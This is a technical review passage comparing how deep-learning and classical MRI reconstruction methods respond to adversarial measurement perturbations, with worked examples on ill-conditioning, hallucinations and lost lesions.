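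In their abstract, they write that deep learning improves performance "without compromising robustness". Their adversarial experiment alone cannot support a claim that strong, which also rests on their separate tests with other datasets and small details. In that experiment, they found that both kinds of method are vulnerable and found no clear difference between them.

### Perturbations that transfer between methods

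A perturbation designed for one method transfers if it also damages another. The results on transfer look contradictory. Antun and colleagues and Darestani and colleagues found little transfer from networks to compressed sensing, but Genzel and colleagues did find it. They perturbed measurements by 8% to mislead the unrolled network, and the same false ellipses appeared when they reconstructed those measurements with total variation. Perturbations designed for total variation did not transfer to the networks.

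Genzel and colleagues interpret the shared ellipses as evidence in the networks' favour. If two very different methods reconstruct the same false object, it probably comes from the perturbed measurements rather than from the reconstruction. The attacker has in effect added the signal of a real ellipse, and a method that left it out would also miss a true ellipse of the same strength.

These results may differ because some of the attacked networks were more stable than others. An attack on a fragile network can exploit a peculiarity of its weights, producing a perturbation that doesn't affect other methods. If the network is stable, the attack has to add a believable object to the measurements, and other methods then reconstruct that object too. This explanation fits the fact that Genzel and colleagues trained their networks with noise. It is plausible but not established, because nobody has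 tested it on both kinds of network with the same raw data.

### Small local errors

The studies so far measured error over the whole image, which can be low on average even when a method makes a large mistake in one place. A diagnosis can depend on a few pixels. In *Localized adversarial artifacts for compressed sensing MRI*, Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2022) adapted Genzel and colleagues' attack to look for such localized mistakes. They divided each image into an 8 by 8 grid of target positions, searched at each position for the perturbation that did the most damage within a radius of five pixels, and kept the one with the largest effect on any single pixel.

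The experiment tested total variation and two Tiramisu networks trained with jittering on 50 drawn ellipse images. Under attack, total variation produced isolated spikes far brighter than anything in the original image, while the same attack affected the networks much less at noise levels above 1%. Perturbations designed for the networks again transferred to total variation, but those designed for total variation did not transfer to the networks.

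Alaifari and colleagues converted each perturbation to an image by zero-filling, then compared the height of each spike with that of the faint spot visible in this image. The average ratio was close to the acceleration factor, at about 9.4, 6.0 and 3.1 for scans along 25, 40 and 80 radial lines.

These numbers follow from arithmetic. An N-pixel image with a single bright pixel contains all N spatial frequencies in equal strength, and each contributes 1/N of the pixel's brightness. If the scanner measures m frequencies, the spot in the zero-filled image has m/N of its full brightness. Because the spot is a simple object, total variation restores it to full brightness, which multiplies its zero-filled brightness by N/m. For 40 lines, this factor is 65,536 / 10,941 ≈ 6.

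The spike appears because compressed sensing can recover a real bright dot from incomplete data, so it also recovers a false one if someone adds its signal to the measurements. Alaifari and colleagues suggest that the networks may have resisted partly because jittering had made them worse at recovering fine detail. The experiment used drawn images and a single coil, so it is weak evidence of how often patients would be affected, but it shows that the ranking of methods can change with the definition of error.

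### Diffusion models

A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images. To reconstruct a scan, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. After each step, the software corrects the image to match the measurements. Training needs finished images rather than pairs of incomplete and full scans, so the same model can work with different sampling patterns.

Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *On Instabilities of Unsupervised Denoising Diffusion Models in Magnetic Resonance Imaging Reconstruction*, tested a diffusion model on brain scans from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, a long-running study of older adults. They trained it on 13,651 scans from 1,970 participants and tested it on 108 scans from other participants. They modeled the scanner as having a single coil.

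The diffusion model was tested with perturbations designed against two ordinary trained networks, ResUnet++ and i-RIM. It was not attacked directly because its reconstruction takes 2,000 evaluations of the network, so the gradient would require a lot of computation. A 1% perturbation designed for ResUnet++ distorted the grey matter in the diffusion model's image. Larger perturbations produced a grainy texture that resembled random noise.

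The correction step may be part of the explanation. Han and colleagues set it to enforce the measured values fully, so the software pulled the image towards the perturbed data at every step. They suggest that this disrupts the gradual removal of noise.

They borrowed the perturbations from other networks. A direct attack could do more damage, so their results probably underestimate the worst case. However, they did not report the effect of random noise of the same size, and that comparison would show how much of the graininess comes from the careful choice of perturbation. They also attacked no classical method, so their suggestion that total variation might be more robust is a hypothesis, and the experiments of Genzel and colleagues give reasons to doubt it.

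The result demonstrates a weakness in another family of learned methods, though this family is not yet the most important in practice. Heckel and colleagues report that the best entries in both the 2020 fastMRI challenge and the 2024 CMRxRecon challenge, a heart imaging competition, were networks trained end to end on pairs of measurements and images.

### A larger test in 2026

In February 2026, Buğday and colleagues returned to raw multi-coil data with an attack designed to add a false line to the image. They averaged results over entire datasets rather than ten examples. On multi-coil knee data, the perturbations changed the zero-filled images by about 2% (NRMSE), the U-Net's output by 23%, and the E2E-VarNet's by 42%. On brain data, they changed the zero-filled images by about 1%, the U-Net's output by 76%, and the E2E-VarNet's by 10%.

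These effects are much larger than those Genzel and colleagues found, but neither network did clearly better than the other. The U-Net's results on brains varied so widely that the standard deviation exceeded the average. On knees, the U-Net had the better NRMSE, but the E2E-VarNet had the better PSNR (31.7 against 28.5 dB) and SSIM (0.93 against 0.82).

Buğday and colleagues did not attack a classical method, and used total variation only as a reference when trying to detect the false structures. They expect, on theoretical grounds, that classical methods are more stable, but acknowledge that there is no consensus. Their conclusion that the networks are unstable to small noise in general goes beyond the experiment, which used only optimised perturbations.

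### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ most in which methods the researchers attacked. Antun et al., Han et al. and Buğday et al. designed perturbations only for networks and found that networks fail. Genzel et al., Darestani et al. and Alaifari et al. also designed perturbations for classical methods, and those methods failed too. These findings are compatible. The apparent conflict comes from treating a classical method's resistance to a perturbation designed for a network as evidence that it resists all perturbations.

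Training noise explains part of the rest, but not AUTOMAP's failure, since AUTOMAP was also trained with noise. AUTOMAP's design alone cannot explain the failure either, because some of the networks that Genzel and colleagues trained also learned the conversion from k-space to image and were about as stable as the others. The amount of training noise may matter, as may how closely it matches the noise in the test.

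The sampling pattern affects both kinds of method. The stable knee results came from measurements along radial lines, whereas Darestani and colleagues removed parallel lines, as is usual with fastMRI. When Genzel and colleagues tried parallel lines on one example, both total variation and Tiramisu became less robust. So some of the difference between the studies probably comes from the measurements rather than the networks.

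The researchers also meant different things by a small perturbation. Genzel and colleagues stopped at 2.5% on knee scans because total variation no longer gave acceptable images beyond that. Darestani and colleagues went up to 8%. Antun and colleagues set no fixed limit and judged by eye whether a change was visible. A method can be stable at 1% and fail at 8%, so calling it unstable means little without giving the noise level.

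Evidence from raw patient data supports the claim that learned methods are sensitive to adversarial noise, but not that they are more sensitive than classical ones. Darestani and colleagues showed this sensitivity for knees, and Buğday and colleagues for knees and brains, with several coils and with networks that researchers use in practice. Only Darestani and colleagues attacked both kinds of method on such data, and they found no difference large enough to trust. Their ten knee scans at a single acceleration are too few to establish that the two are equally robust. The only classical method they tested was compressed sensing, so the comparison leaves out SENSE and GRAPPA.

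## Why small measurement errors become large image errors

Classical and learned methods rely on the same forward operator A, so when both fail under small perturbations, A may be the cause. Some changes to an image do not affect the measurements, and these form the null space of A. A is ill-conditioned when other changes affect the measurements so little that a small measurement error can hide them.

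### A two-pixel example

Suppose two pixels overlap in an aliased image, and two coils record them with almost the same sensitivities:

y₁ = x₁ + 0.9x₂
y₂ = 0.9x₁ + x₂

In matrix form, A = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]]. If both pixels brighten by the same amount, each coil's signal rises by 1.9 times that amount. If one pixel brightens and the other darkens by the same amount, the effects nearly cancel, and each signal changes by only 0.1 times that amount. The factors 1.9 and 0.1 are the singular values of A, which measure how strongly the coils record each kind of change.

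Solving the equations reverses this by dividing the difference between the readings by 0.1, so a measurement error of 0.02 in that direction becomes an image error of 0.2. If the true pixels are 1 and 0.8, the coils should record 1.72 and 1.70. An error of 0.02 raises one reading by 0.014 and lowers the other by the same amount, which is less than 1% of the measurements. The solution becomes 1.14 and 0.66, an image error of about 16%. The coils in the earlier SENSE example differed more, with a smaller singular value of about 0.6, so the same error could grow to only 0.034.

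A common remedy is a Tikhonov penalty, which discourages large pixel values. It replaces the exact solution with the image that minimises

‖Ax − y‖² + μ‖x‖²

For a direction with singular value σ, this multiplies a measurement error by σ/(σ² + μ) instead of 1/σ, and keeps a fraction σ²/(σ² + μ) of the true signal. With μ = 0.01, the results are:

| Change in the image | Singular value | Image error from a 0.02 measurement error, no penalty | Same error with the penalty | True signal kept with the penalty |
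|---|---|---|---|---|
| both pixels together | 1.9 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 99.7% |
| one pixel against the other | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 50% |

The penalty halves the amplified error, but it also halves the true difference between the pixels. Even with perfect measurements, the reconstructed pixels are about 0.95 and 0.85 instead of 1 and 0.8, so the image is slightly blurred.

If the two coils had identical sensitivities, the smaller singular value would be exactly 0, and the coils would record only the sum of the pixels. The smallest image that fits the data gives both pixels the same value, so it misses any difference between them. It is stable, however, because no image could make the two coils give different readings, so an error that moves the readings in opposite directions has no effect. Any difference that a method shows between the pixels must come from its assumptions or its training.

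When a single coil samples the regular k-space grid, every singular value is 1 or 0 (up to a common scale), because the Fourier transform preserves size and the mask keeps or drops each sample. Such a scan has a null space but no weakly measured directions. The single-coil experiments of Antun and colleagues and of Genzel and colleagues therefore could not have revealed ill-conditioning, which arises with the overlapping coils of a clinical scanner.

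### Attacks on SENSE, GRAPPA and compressed sensing

In 2021, Zhang, Jia and colleagues attacked the classical methods that hospitals use (*Instabilities in Conventional Multi-Coil MRI Reconstruction with Small Adversarial Perturbations*). They undersampled raw fastMRI scans of the knee (15 coils) and brain (16 coils) to R = 4, keeping 24 central lines. Their main target was CG-SENSE, a version of SENSE that approaches the least-squares solution iteratively, and they ran it for ten iterations.

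The attack perturbed the zero-filled image instead of k-space, because samples at the centre of k-space are so much stronger than those further out that one limit for all of them would make little sense. It used a single gradient calculation to move every pixel value up or down, whichever raised the error, by 1/255 of the image's peak. This is about one level on a screen with 256 grey levels.

| Method | Sampling at R = 4 | Target of the attack | Result at R = 4 | Result at R = 2, even spacing |
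|---|---|---|---|---|
| CG-SENSE | even and random | CG-SENSE | visible failure | minor changes |
| GRAPPA | even | CG-SENSE | visible failure | minor changes |
| Compressed sensing | random | CG-SENSE | visible failure | not reported |
| Unrolled network | even | the network itself | visible failure | not reported |

GRAPPA and compressed sensing failed under a perturbation designed for CG-SENSE, so one designed for them could do more damage. In contrast, Darestani and colleagues found that perturbations designed for a U-Net barely affected compressed sensing. The CG-SENSE perturbation probably transferred because it exploits the weak directions of A, which affect every method that uses the same coils and mask.

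At R = 2 the attack caused only minor changes, which supports this explanation, because the equations are better conditioned when fewer lines are missing. These results are also the most relevant to ordinary hospital scans. But they do not establish that the methods are safe at R = 2, because a one-step attack is a weak search.

Zhang and colleagues also added a Tikhonov penalty to CG-SENSE and saw the same trade-off on real scans as in the two-pixel example. Stronger penalties reduced the damage from the attack but left more aliasing and blur in the image.

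The paper shows only example reconstructions, with no error scores, averages, or comparison with random changes of the same size. The perturbation may also be larger than it looks, because zero-filling weakens the faint directions a second time. In the two-pixel example, a change of 0.002 in the zero-filled image corresponds to 0.02 in the measurements and 0.2 in the final image. Zhang and colleagues give no relative noise level for k-space, so it is unclear whether their attack was smaller than the 2.5% or 8% perturbations in other studies.

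### Which part of the unrolled network failed

In the unrolled network that Zhang and colleagues attacked, the data-consistency step combines u, the image from the convolutional network, with the zero-filled image z:

x = (AᴴA + μI)⁻¹(z + μu)

where Aᴴ is the conjugate transpose of A. This is the Tikhonov solution again, except that the penalty pulls the image towards u instead of towards zero. In the two-pixel example with μ = 0.01, half of the difference between the pixels would come from the measurements and half from the network. The network can therefore restore detail that an ordinary Tikhonov penalty would blur, but that detail is a guess based on earlier scans.

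Zhang and colleagues designed a perturbation against the whole network, then passed the perturbed image once through each part separately. The convolutional network's output hardly changed, while the data-consistency step produced strong artefacts. They concluded that the attack mainly exploits the data-consistency step, which is linear and whose only learned parameter is the weight μ. They suggested that training should favour solutions with a larger μ, but did not test this.

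The finding may not apply to every unrolled network. The E2E-VarNet's data-consistency step does not solve a system of equations, so a single pass through it cannot amplify an error in the same way. Studying a single pass also misses the effect of repetition, because the convolutional network receives the artefacts from the previous step and may strengthen or remove them.

### The shape of the sampling mask

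The choice of k-space samples matters as well as their number. Total variation and Tiramisu both became less robust when Genzel and colleagues switched to parallel lines. A plausible reason is that parallel lines leave all their gaps along one axis, so a recognisable structure can more easily fall mostly within the gaps. Weak directions of A cannot explain the change, because the data came from a single coil.

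This is based on one knee image, and the examples differed in data type and acceleration as well as in mask. However, the parallel-line example had the lower acceleration, which should have made reconstruction easier, so acceleration does not explain its greater vulnerability.

### Two images with almost the same measurements

The two-pixel example concerns a linear method. In *The troublesome kernel* ("kernel" is another name for the null space), Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020) considered any reconstruction method. The first version was subtitled "why deep learning for inverse problems is typically unstable". The revised version, which *SIAM Review* published in 2025, dropped that subtitle and presents most of the results as limits on every method.

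The central theorem needs only two images, x and x′, and a continuous method Rec. It assumes that the method reconstructs both images with an error below η, and that their measurements differ by at most η. The two outputs must then differ by at least ‖x − x′‖ − 2η, although the inputs differ by no more than η. Somewhere near Ax, the method therefore amplifies a measurement change by at least

(‖x − x′‖ − 2η) / η

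If the images differ clearly and η is small, this factor is large. A perturbation of size η can then change the reconstruction from x to x′. If x′ contains a tumour and x does not, this perturbation adds a false tumour, and the reverse perturbation removes a real one.

In the first version, Gottschling and colleagues built such a pair by adding a small tumour of size 0.4 to an image, which changed its measurements by only 0.0056. A method that reconstructs both images to within 0.0056 must amplify some change in the measurements by a factor of about 70. When they trained a network to recover both images approximately, small perturbations made it add or remove the tumour. Compressed sensing was stable, but it missed the tumour even without a perturbation.

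The accuracy-stability trade-off arises when the scanner barely records the difference between two images, x and x′. No method can both reliably tell these images apart and ignore small measurement errors that look like the difference between them. Agreement with the measurements does not remove the problem. A method that reconstructs x and x′ perfectly also agrees perfectly with the measurements of both, but it still has to amplify the small difference between those measurements.

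Gottschling and colleagues illustrated the trade-off by training three copies of an unrolled network on 25,000 ellipse images, one with no noise in the measurements, one with a little and one with a lot. The network trained without noise was the most accurate and the least stable in a worst-case test on ten images. The one trained with the most noise was the most stable, but it failed to reproduce letters added to a test image, which the other two recovered well.

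### False details from a stable method

A method can also hallucinate without being unstable. Suppose it reconstructs an image x + d within an error of δ, where d is a detail whose measurements are no larger than δ. Suppose also that it never amplifies a measurement change by more than a factor L, which mathematicians call its Lipschitz constant. If the next patient's image is x, without the detail, and the measurement error e is at most δ, then

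Rec(Ax + e) = x + d + z, with ‖z‖ ≤ (1 + 2L)δ

The two patients' measurements differ by at most 2δ, so the outputs differ by at most 2Lδ, and the method's original error adds another δ. If L is moderate and δ is small, the second patient's image contains nearly all of the first patient's detail.

To demonstrate this, Gottschling and colleagues trained a U-Net on 1,200 fastMRI brain images and one more with two added shapes, a thumb and a Mickey Mouse. They designed the Mickey Mouse to lie in the null space, so adding it didn't change the measurements, while the thumb changed them strongly. Given the same brain without either shape, the network drew the Mickey Mouse but not the thumb. The experiment used simulated single-coil measurements of 20% of k-space, so it demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often it affects patients.

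A related theorem about the best possible method shows that training for a small error on known images can make the worst-case error larger than necessary. Suppose two images differ by a null-space detail of size 0.5, and only one of them is in the training set. Their measurements are identical, so a method that reproduces the training image perfectly has an error of 0.5 on the other. Returning the image halfway between them would limit the error to 0.25 in both cases, but a doctor would then see a half-strength detail in both patients.

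Gottschling and colleagues also prove that a method with a small training error will hallucinate with high probability on infinitely many possible collections of images. They construct these collections by taking a training image and adding versions of a chosen, barely measured detail. Real patients' images need not resemble such a collection.

### Guarantees for compressed sensing

Compressed sensing escapes these theorems when its assumptions hold. The main one is the robust null space property. Let c be the list of wavelet coefficients that describes a change h to the image, c_S any s of those coefficients and c_rest all the others. The property requires

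‖c_S‖₂ ≤ (ρ/√s) ‖c_rest‖₁ + γ‖Ah‖₂

for every such change, with fixed constants ρ below 1 and γ above 0. Here ‖·‖₂ is the Euclidean norm and ‖·‖₁ the sum of absolute values. If h is in the null space, the last term is zero, so a few coefficients cannot dominate the rest. In other words, a change that a few wavelets can describe must leave a trace in the measurements.

Under this condition, the reconstruction error is at most

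C₁ · (distance of the image from a sparse one) + C₂ · (noise limit)

where the constants depend only on ρ and γ. Two sparse images with nearly the same measurements must then be nearly the same image, so the dangerous pairs do not exist among the images that the method is designed for. If an image is not close to sparse, the first term is large and the guarantee is of little use. Gottschling and colleagues add that when a wavelet method fails, it usually produces recognisable wavelet patterns instead of believable anatomy.

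The attack by Zhang and colleagues still damaged compressed-sensing reconstructions. The theorem is correct, so at least one of its conditions must have failed to give useful protection. The coils and mask may have satisfied the property only with large constants or not at all, the image may not have been sparse enough, or the perturbation may have been large in k-space. Their software also used a penalty weight tuned for clean images, whereas the guarantee assumes a noise limit that covers the actual error.

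### Stable networks that training cannot reach

Classical theorems show that neural networks can approximate any continuous function, so a stable, accurate network exists whenever the problem has a stable solution. But these theorems do not provide a way to find that network. In *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?* (2021), Colbrook, Antun and Hansen studied whether an algorithm can find one.

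Colbrook and colleagues, who published the work in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022, studied networks that solve the minimisation problems of compressed sensing. They assumed that a computer knows the matrix, the measurements and the training solutions only approximately, though to any precision it requests. They proved that for any whole number K above 2, there are families of such problems with three properties:

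- No training algorithm, even a randomised one, can be relied on to find a network accurate to K digits.
- An algorithm can reach K − 1 digits, but it may need arbitrarily many training examples.
- An algorithm can reach K − 2 digits with a limited number of examples.

The problems in these families are well-conditioned by the standard measures, so ill-conditioning is not the cause. How much the barrier matters in practice depends on how large an error it imposes. In the numerical example in *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?*, the networks could not get below an error of about 0.3 for one family, 0.003 for another and 0.000003 for a third. An error of 0.3 would ruin an MRI image, but nobody would notice one of 0.000003. The theorem does not specify the size of this error for patient scans.

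The same work shows that an algorithm can construct stable networks, called FIRENETs, if the matrix satisfies a version of the robust null space property that treats each wavelet scale separately. Their error is at most the sum of a multiple of the measurement error, a term for the image's distance from a sparse one, and a remainder that shrinks exponentially as the network gains layers. When Colbrook and colleagues searched for worst-case perturbations against a FIRENET, using the image and sampling on which AUTOMAP had failed, the FIRENET remained stable.

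A FIRENET is closer to compressed sensing than to a U-Net. Its layers carry out the steps of a sparse minimisation, and its weights come from the sampling matrix and the assumed sparsity rather than from training on earlier patients' scans. The guarantee for MRI also relies on specially designed random sampling of k-space and a wavelet representation of the image, so it does not automatically cover the parallel lines and multiple coils of an ordinary clinical scan.

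### From the theorems to patient images

A trained network's robustness depends crucially on whether two realistic patient images can differ in a medically important way and still have nearly the same measurements. Gottschling and colleagues point out that the null space is huge, since a single-coil scan at R = 4 leaves three quarters of the image's dimensions unmeasured. However, most changes in the null space look like clutter rather than a difference between two patients, and additional coils measure many of them at least weakly.

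The tumour in their example was also a special case, because they gave it almost no low-frequency content and the mask sampled mainly low frequencies. A real tumour that is brighter or darker than its surroundings changes the centre of k-space, which scanners normally measure in full. Thin structures such as a meniscus tear are a greater concern, because more of their signal lies further from the centre, where there are gaps in the measurements.

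Researchers could check this for a given scanner setting by taking a labelled lesion from fastMRI+, estimating the image without it, and calculating how much the measurements change. If the change is smaller than the scanner's noise, no method can reliably detect the lesion from that scan alone, and a sharp lesion in the reconstruction would be largely a guess. If the change is well above the noise, the theorems do not rule out a method that is both accurate and stable for that lesion.

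The theorems set a minimum sensitivity for a given accuracy, but a network may be far more sensitive than that minimum. For example, the null space did not make the failures that Antun and colleagues found unavoidable, since compressed sensing worked with the same measurements. The theorems also don't establish whether a trained network or compressed sensing is better on real scans, because nobody has shown that the assumptions behind the classical guarantees hold there with useful constants. They prove that random noise has a non-zero chance of triggering a failure, but that chance could be too small to matter in a hospital.

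## Perturbations that hide a lesion or add a false structure

A reconstruction can lose a lesion without any attack. Knoll, Murrell and colleagues (2020), in *Advancing machine learning for MR image reconstruction with an open competition*, report two examples from the 2019 fastMRI challenge. In one knee, the full scan showed a tear in the meniscus, a pad of cartilage between the thigh bone and the shin bone, but none of the four best multi-coil entries at R = 8 showed it clearly. In another knee, the four best entries at R = 4 all missed a small osteophyte (a bony outgrowth). Those entries' average SSIM of about 0.93 did not reveal the omission.

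Knoll and colleagues caution that any method might have missed the osteophyte at this acceleration. All 33 challenge entries used trained networks, so the results cannot show whether an untrained method would have missed it too. Somewhat reassuringly, the best entries at R = 8 handled an artefact from a metal implant well.

If a lesion disappears because the remaining measurements no longer contain it, only more or different measurements can bring it back. Otherwise, a better reconstruction method could have shown it.

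### Lost features and hallucinations

A lost feature is a real structure missing from the reconstruction, and a hallucination is a plausible structure that appears in the reconstruction but not in the patient. Hallucinations also occur without attacks. Buğday and colleagues reproduce an example from the 2020 challenge in which a network drew an extra sulcus, a groove in the brain's surface. After that challenge, Muckley and colleagues listed hallucinations among the problems that needed more research.

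*On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues, 2020) calls a missing structure a "false negative structure" and an added one a "false positive structure". It defines a hallucination by its cause, as an error that comes from a method's assumptions or training rather than from faulty measurements.

To make this exact, they split every image into a part that the measurements determine reliably and a part that they do not. Let A⁺ be the truncated pseudoinverse, which inverts the forward operator A along directions with singular values above a chosen threshold and ignores all other directions. The two parts of the true image x are

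x_meas = A⁺Ax and x_null = x − A⁺Ax

Here x_null covers the null space and also the directions that A records too weakly to invert safely. A reconstruction x̂ splits in the same way, which gives two maps of its errors:

- The measurement-space map is x̂_meas − A⁺y, where y is the measured data.
- The null-space map is x̂_null − x_null, except that it is zero at every pixel where x̂_null is zero.

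In the earlier two-pixel example, the singular values were 1.9 and 0.1. With a threshold between them, the true pixels 1 and 0.8 split into 0.9 and 0.9, which the coils measure well, and 0.1 and −0.1, which they barely measure. If a network returns 0.7 and 1.1 from noiseless data, its measured part is again 0.9 and 0.9, so the measurement-space map is zero. Its null part is −0.2 and 0.2 instead of 0.1 and −0.1, so the null-space map is −0.3 and 0.3. The network has made the wrong pixel brighter, yet its output still agrees with the reliable part of the data.

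By this definition, a method that adds nothing beyond the reliable measurements cannot hallucinate, although it can still lose a lesion. Classical methods can hallucinate too. Bhadra and colleagues simulated single-coil scans at R = 3 from fastMRI brain images and added random phase errors to imitate a mismatch between the model and the scanner. Total variation and an untrained network smoothed away fine structures, and these errors appeared in the null-space map. On brains similar to the training images, the U-Net did better than both, with a median SSIM of 0.84 in the regions that the maps marked as hallucinated, compared with 0.71 for total variation and 0.73 for the untrained network. All three methods also produced a false structure caused by the phase errors. An ordinary error map showed this structure, but the null-space map left it out, as intended.

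The null-space map requires the true image, so nobody can compute it for a patient who has only had an accelerated scan. It also needs further processing to pick out errors that matter to a doctor. Bhadra and colleagues discarded marked regions smaller than 100 pixels, which could exclude many small lesions.

No method can reliably detect a lesion that changes the measurements by less than the scanner's noise. If the change is well above the noise, however, the scanner has measured the lesion, and the method may be at fault if the reconstruction omits it.

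Splitting the image into measured and null parts also narrows down how a small attack can produce a large false structure. With a single coil, every singular value of A is 1 or 0, so if the reconstruction agrees with the perturbed data, a perturbation e changes the measured part of the image by at most ‖e‖. Any larger change must therefore lie in the null space or make the image inconsistent with the perturbed data. With several coils, a large change can also lie along directions where A has small nonzero singular values.

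### Searching for features that networks lose

The meniscus example led Cheng, Calivá and colleagues to search for small features that a network would fail to recover (*Addressing The False Negative Problem of Deep Learning MRI Reconstruction Models*, 2020). They considered two explanations for lost lesions: undersampling either removes all information about them or leaves a weakened signal that the network has rarely seen in training. *Adversarial Robust Training of Deep Learning MRI Reconstruction Models* (Calivá, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) extended the work to real lesions.

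Their attack adds a small visible feature d to the true image x and computes the measurements of the altered image. The search looks for the d that

maximises the error of Rec(A(x + d)) in and around d

Here d is a feature of the patient being imaged, whereas the adversarial noise in earlier sections is an error in the measurements. The network receives correct measurements of a patient with this feature, so it should reconstruct the feature if the data contain enough information.

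Calivá and colleagues used the emulated single-coil knee data from fastMRI to attack the U-Net and i-RIM, an iterative network that had won the single-coil track of the 2019 challenge. For each validation image, they drew 11 random shapes of ten connected pixels, placed them at random positions near the centre, and kept the one that the network reconstructed worst. They counted that shape as lost if the normalised squared error in the shape and a five-pixel border exceeded 0.25.

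They then retrained both networks on images with randomly inserted features and gave the error around each feature ten times the usual weight. In a separate experiment, they gave the extra weight to real lesions instead. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Network | R | Original training | Extra training on inserted features | Extra training on real lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
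| U-Net | 4 | 88.9% | 3.4% | 88.1% |
| i-RIM | 4 | 10.6% | 0.01% | 17.4% |
| U-Net | 8 | 93.0% | 13.4% | 93.0% |
| i-RIM | 8 | 91.0% | 2.9% | 92.8% |

Eleven random attempts are a weak search, so the true worst case may be worse. Even so, the original U-Net lost a feature in almost nine out of ten images at R = 4. Cheng and colleagues also tested i-RIM on features they had found by attacking the U-Net, and 89% of these attacks succeeded. Some features therefore seem difficult for more than one network, although both were trained on the same knee scans.

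Calivá and colleagues checked whether the measurements still contained the features by comparing the zero-filled images with and without each feature. They accepted a feature only if the mean squared difference exceeded a set tolerance. More than 99% of features passed in every setting, so undersampling had rarely erased a feature completely.

This test is easy to pass because a compact spot spreads its signal over all of k-space, so any ordinary sampling mask catches part of it. That part may still be too weak to identify the feature. The retraining results are better evidence. The retrained U-Net recovered most features from the same kind of measurements, so the data must have contained enough information for a network trained to find them. The strength of the remaining signal was also a weak predictor of which features the networks lost (its correlation with the attack error was only −0.14).

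Retraining barely changed whole-image quality. At R = 4, the U-Net's SSIM went from 0.721 to 0.719. A score like this cannot rule out that the retrained network occasionally adds a small false spot.

### From inserted features to real lesions

A ten-pixel shape is a crude imitation of a torn meniscus or damaged cartilage. A radiologist on the team therefore labelled 468 training scans and 97 validation scans, all fat-suppressed, so that the retrained networks could be tested on real abnormalities. The validation set had 157 labelled abnormalities: 51 cartilage lesions, 79 bone marrow lesions, 22 meniscal lesions and 5 cysts.

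Calivá and colleagues measured the normalised squared error inside the boxes around these abnormalities.

| Network | R | Original training | Extra training on inserted features | Extra training on real lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 4 | 0.052 | 0.053 | 0.054 |
| i-RIM | 4 | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.042 |
| U-Net | 8 | 0.092 | 0.091 | 0.089 |
| i-RIM | 8 | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.064 |

Training on inserted features cut the U-Net's error on those features by 93% at R = 4, but it raised or lowered the error on real lesions by less than 2%. Training on real lesions worked better for i-RIM, whose lesion error fell by about 9% at both accelerations. The improvement was statistically significant for most types of lesion, but not for the menisci at R = 8.

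Training on real lesions also did not make the networks better at preserving inserted features, and i-RIM lost them more often than before at R = 4. Good performance on one kind of feature is therefore weak evidence of good performance on the other. The attack shows that a network can miss small structures that the scanner has measured, but the attack's success rate is a poor estimate of how often the network will miss a patient's lesion.

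Calivá and colleagues also trained a separate network to detect abnormalities in small image patches, then applied it to the reconstructions. On patches of 32 by 32 pixels at R = 4, it missed 10.3% of abnormal patches in the original U-Net's images and 9.8% in images from the U-Net trained on inserted features. The 4.8% reduction in the abstract matches this difference relative to the original rate, but the absolute difference is half a percentage point and was not statistically significant.

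The classifier's results are also uncertain evidence. It missed more abnormal patches in the full scans (13.9%) than in the U-Net's reconstructions, because it labelled more patches of every kind as abnormal in the reconstructions. With larger patches of 64 by 64 pixels, it missed fewer in the full scans than in the reconstructions, as expected. The radiologist saw only slight improvements in the retrained networks' images, and Calivá and colleagues accept that one reader's opinion is not enough.

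### Comparing methods on the same small features

Cheng and Calivá and their colleagues attacked only networks, so their experiments cannot show whether classical methods lose fewer lesions. Darestani and colleagues compared networks with classical methods on raw multi-coil knee data at R = 4, without adversarial noise. In 22 images, they measured the mean squared error within each lesion that Cheng and colleagues had labelled.

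The E2E-VarNet recovered the lesions best, followed by the U-Net, the untrained ConvDecoder and compressed sensing with wavelets. The methods ranked the same way on overall image quality, and lesion error fell almost linearly as average SSIM rose. On these data, the networks' better overall scores did not come with worse recovery of small lesions. The result also supports the caution of Knoll and colleagues, because a classical method would probably not have recovered the osteophyte.

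These are averages over 22 images, so a network could still occasionally erase a lesion that compressed sensing would show faintly. A lower squared error also does not guarantee that a doctor can recognise the lesion, because removing a thin tear may change fewer pixels than a harmless difference in brightness across the same box.

To compare methods on the same features, Darestani and colleagues moved a bright square of 3 by 3 pixels across a test image and reconstructed the image with the square at every position. They did not use the search of Cheng and colleagues because it might come closer to the worst feature for one method than for another. All the methods, including compressed sensing, performed better at some positions than at others, so this weakness is not unique to trained networks. Compressed sensing and the E2E-VarNet both performed worse in dark regions.

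### Adversarial noise aimed at a lesion

Morshuis and colleagues returned to adversarial noise but concentrated its effect on a lesion. They used raw multi-coil knee scans and the boxes from fastMRI+. If k is the full k-space data and M the sampling mask, their attack

maximises ‖S ⊙ (Rec(M(k + e)) − x)‖ subject to ‖eᵢ‖ ≤ η‖kᵢ‖ for every coil i

where S is 1 inside the box and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies the images pixel by pixel. The attack ignores everything outside the box. They searched with ten steps of projected gradient descent, at R = 4 and R = 8, for noise levels η up to 2.5%.

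Their reduced E2E-VarNet had 8 repetitions instead of 12, and its U-Nets had half as many channels (the parallel feature maps that a network computes). They also halved the channels of the separate U-Net. They expected the full-size networks to behave similarly but did not test them.

The E2E-VarNet had the higher SSIM inside the boxes from the start and at every noise level. But both networks lost quality at a similar rate as the noise increased, so the E2E-VarNet's repeated data-consistency steps gave no clear extra protection.

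Morshuis and colleagues examined the images with a senior radiologist. In one knee, the full scan showed a mild sprain of the anterior cruciate ligament. After a 2% attack at R = 8, the U-Net's image showed a thickened, swollen ligament that a doctor could mistake for an acute injury, while the E2E-VarNet's image could suggest an old tear. In another knee, where the ligament was ruptured, an attack on the E2E-VarNet made the ligament look more even and better defined, which could lead a doctor to miss the rupture.

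In the sprain example, adding the same perturbation to the fully sampled scan changed the image very little. The damage therefore depended on undersampling and reconstruction, since the perturbation alone did not add a strong false ligament to the data. These are selected examples, however, and Morshuis and colleagues did not count how many diagnoses changed, compare several readers or attack a classical reconstruction method.

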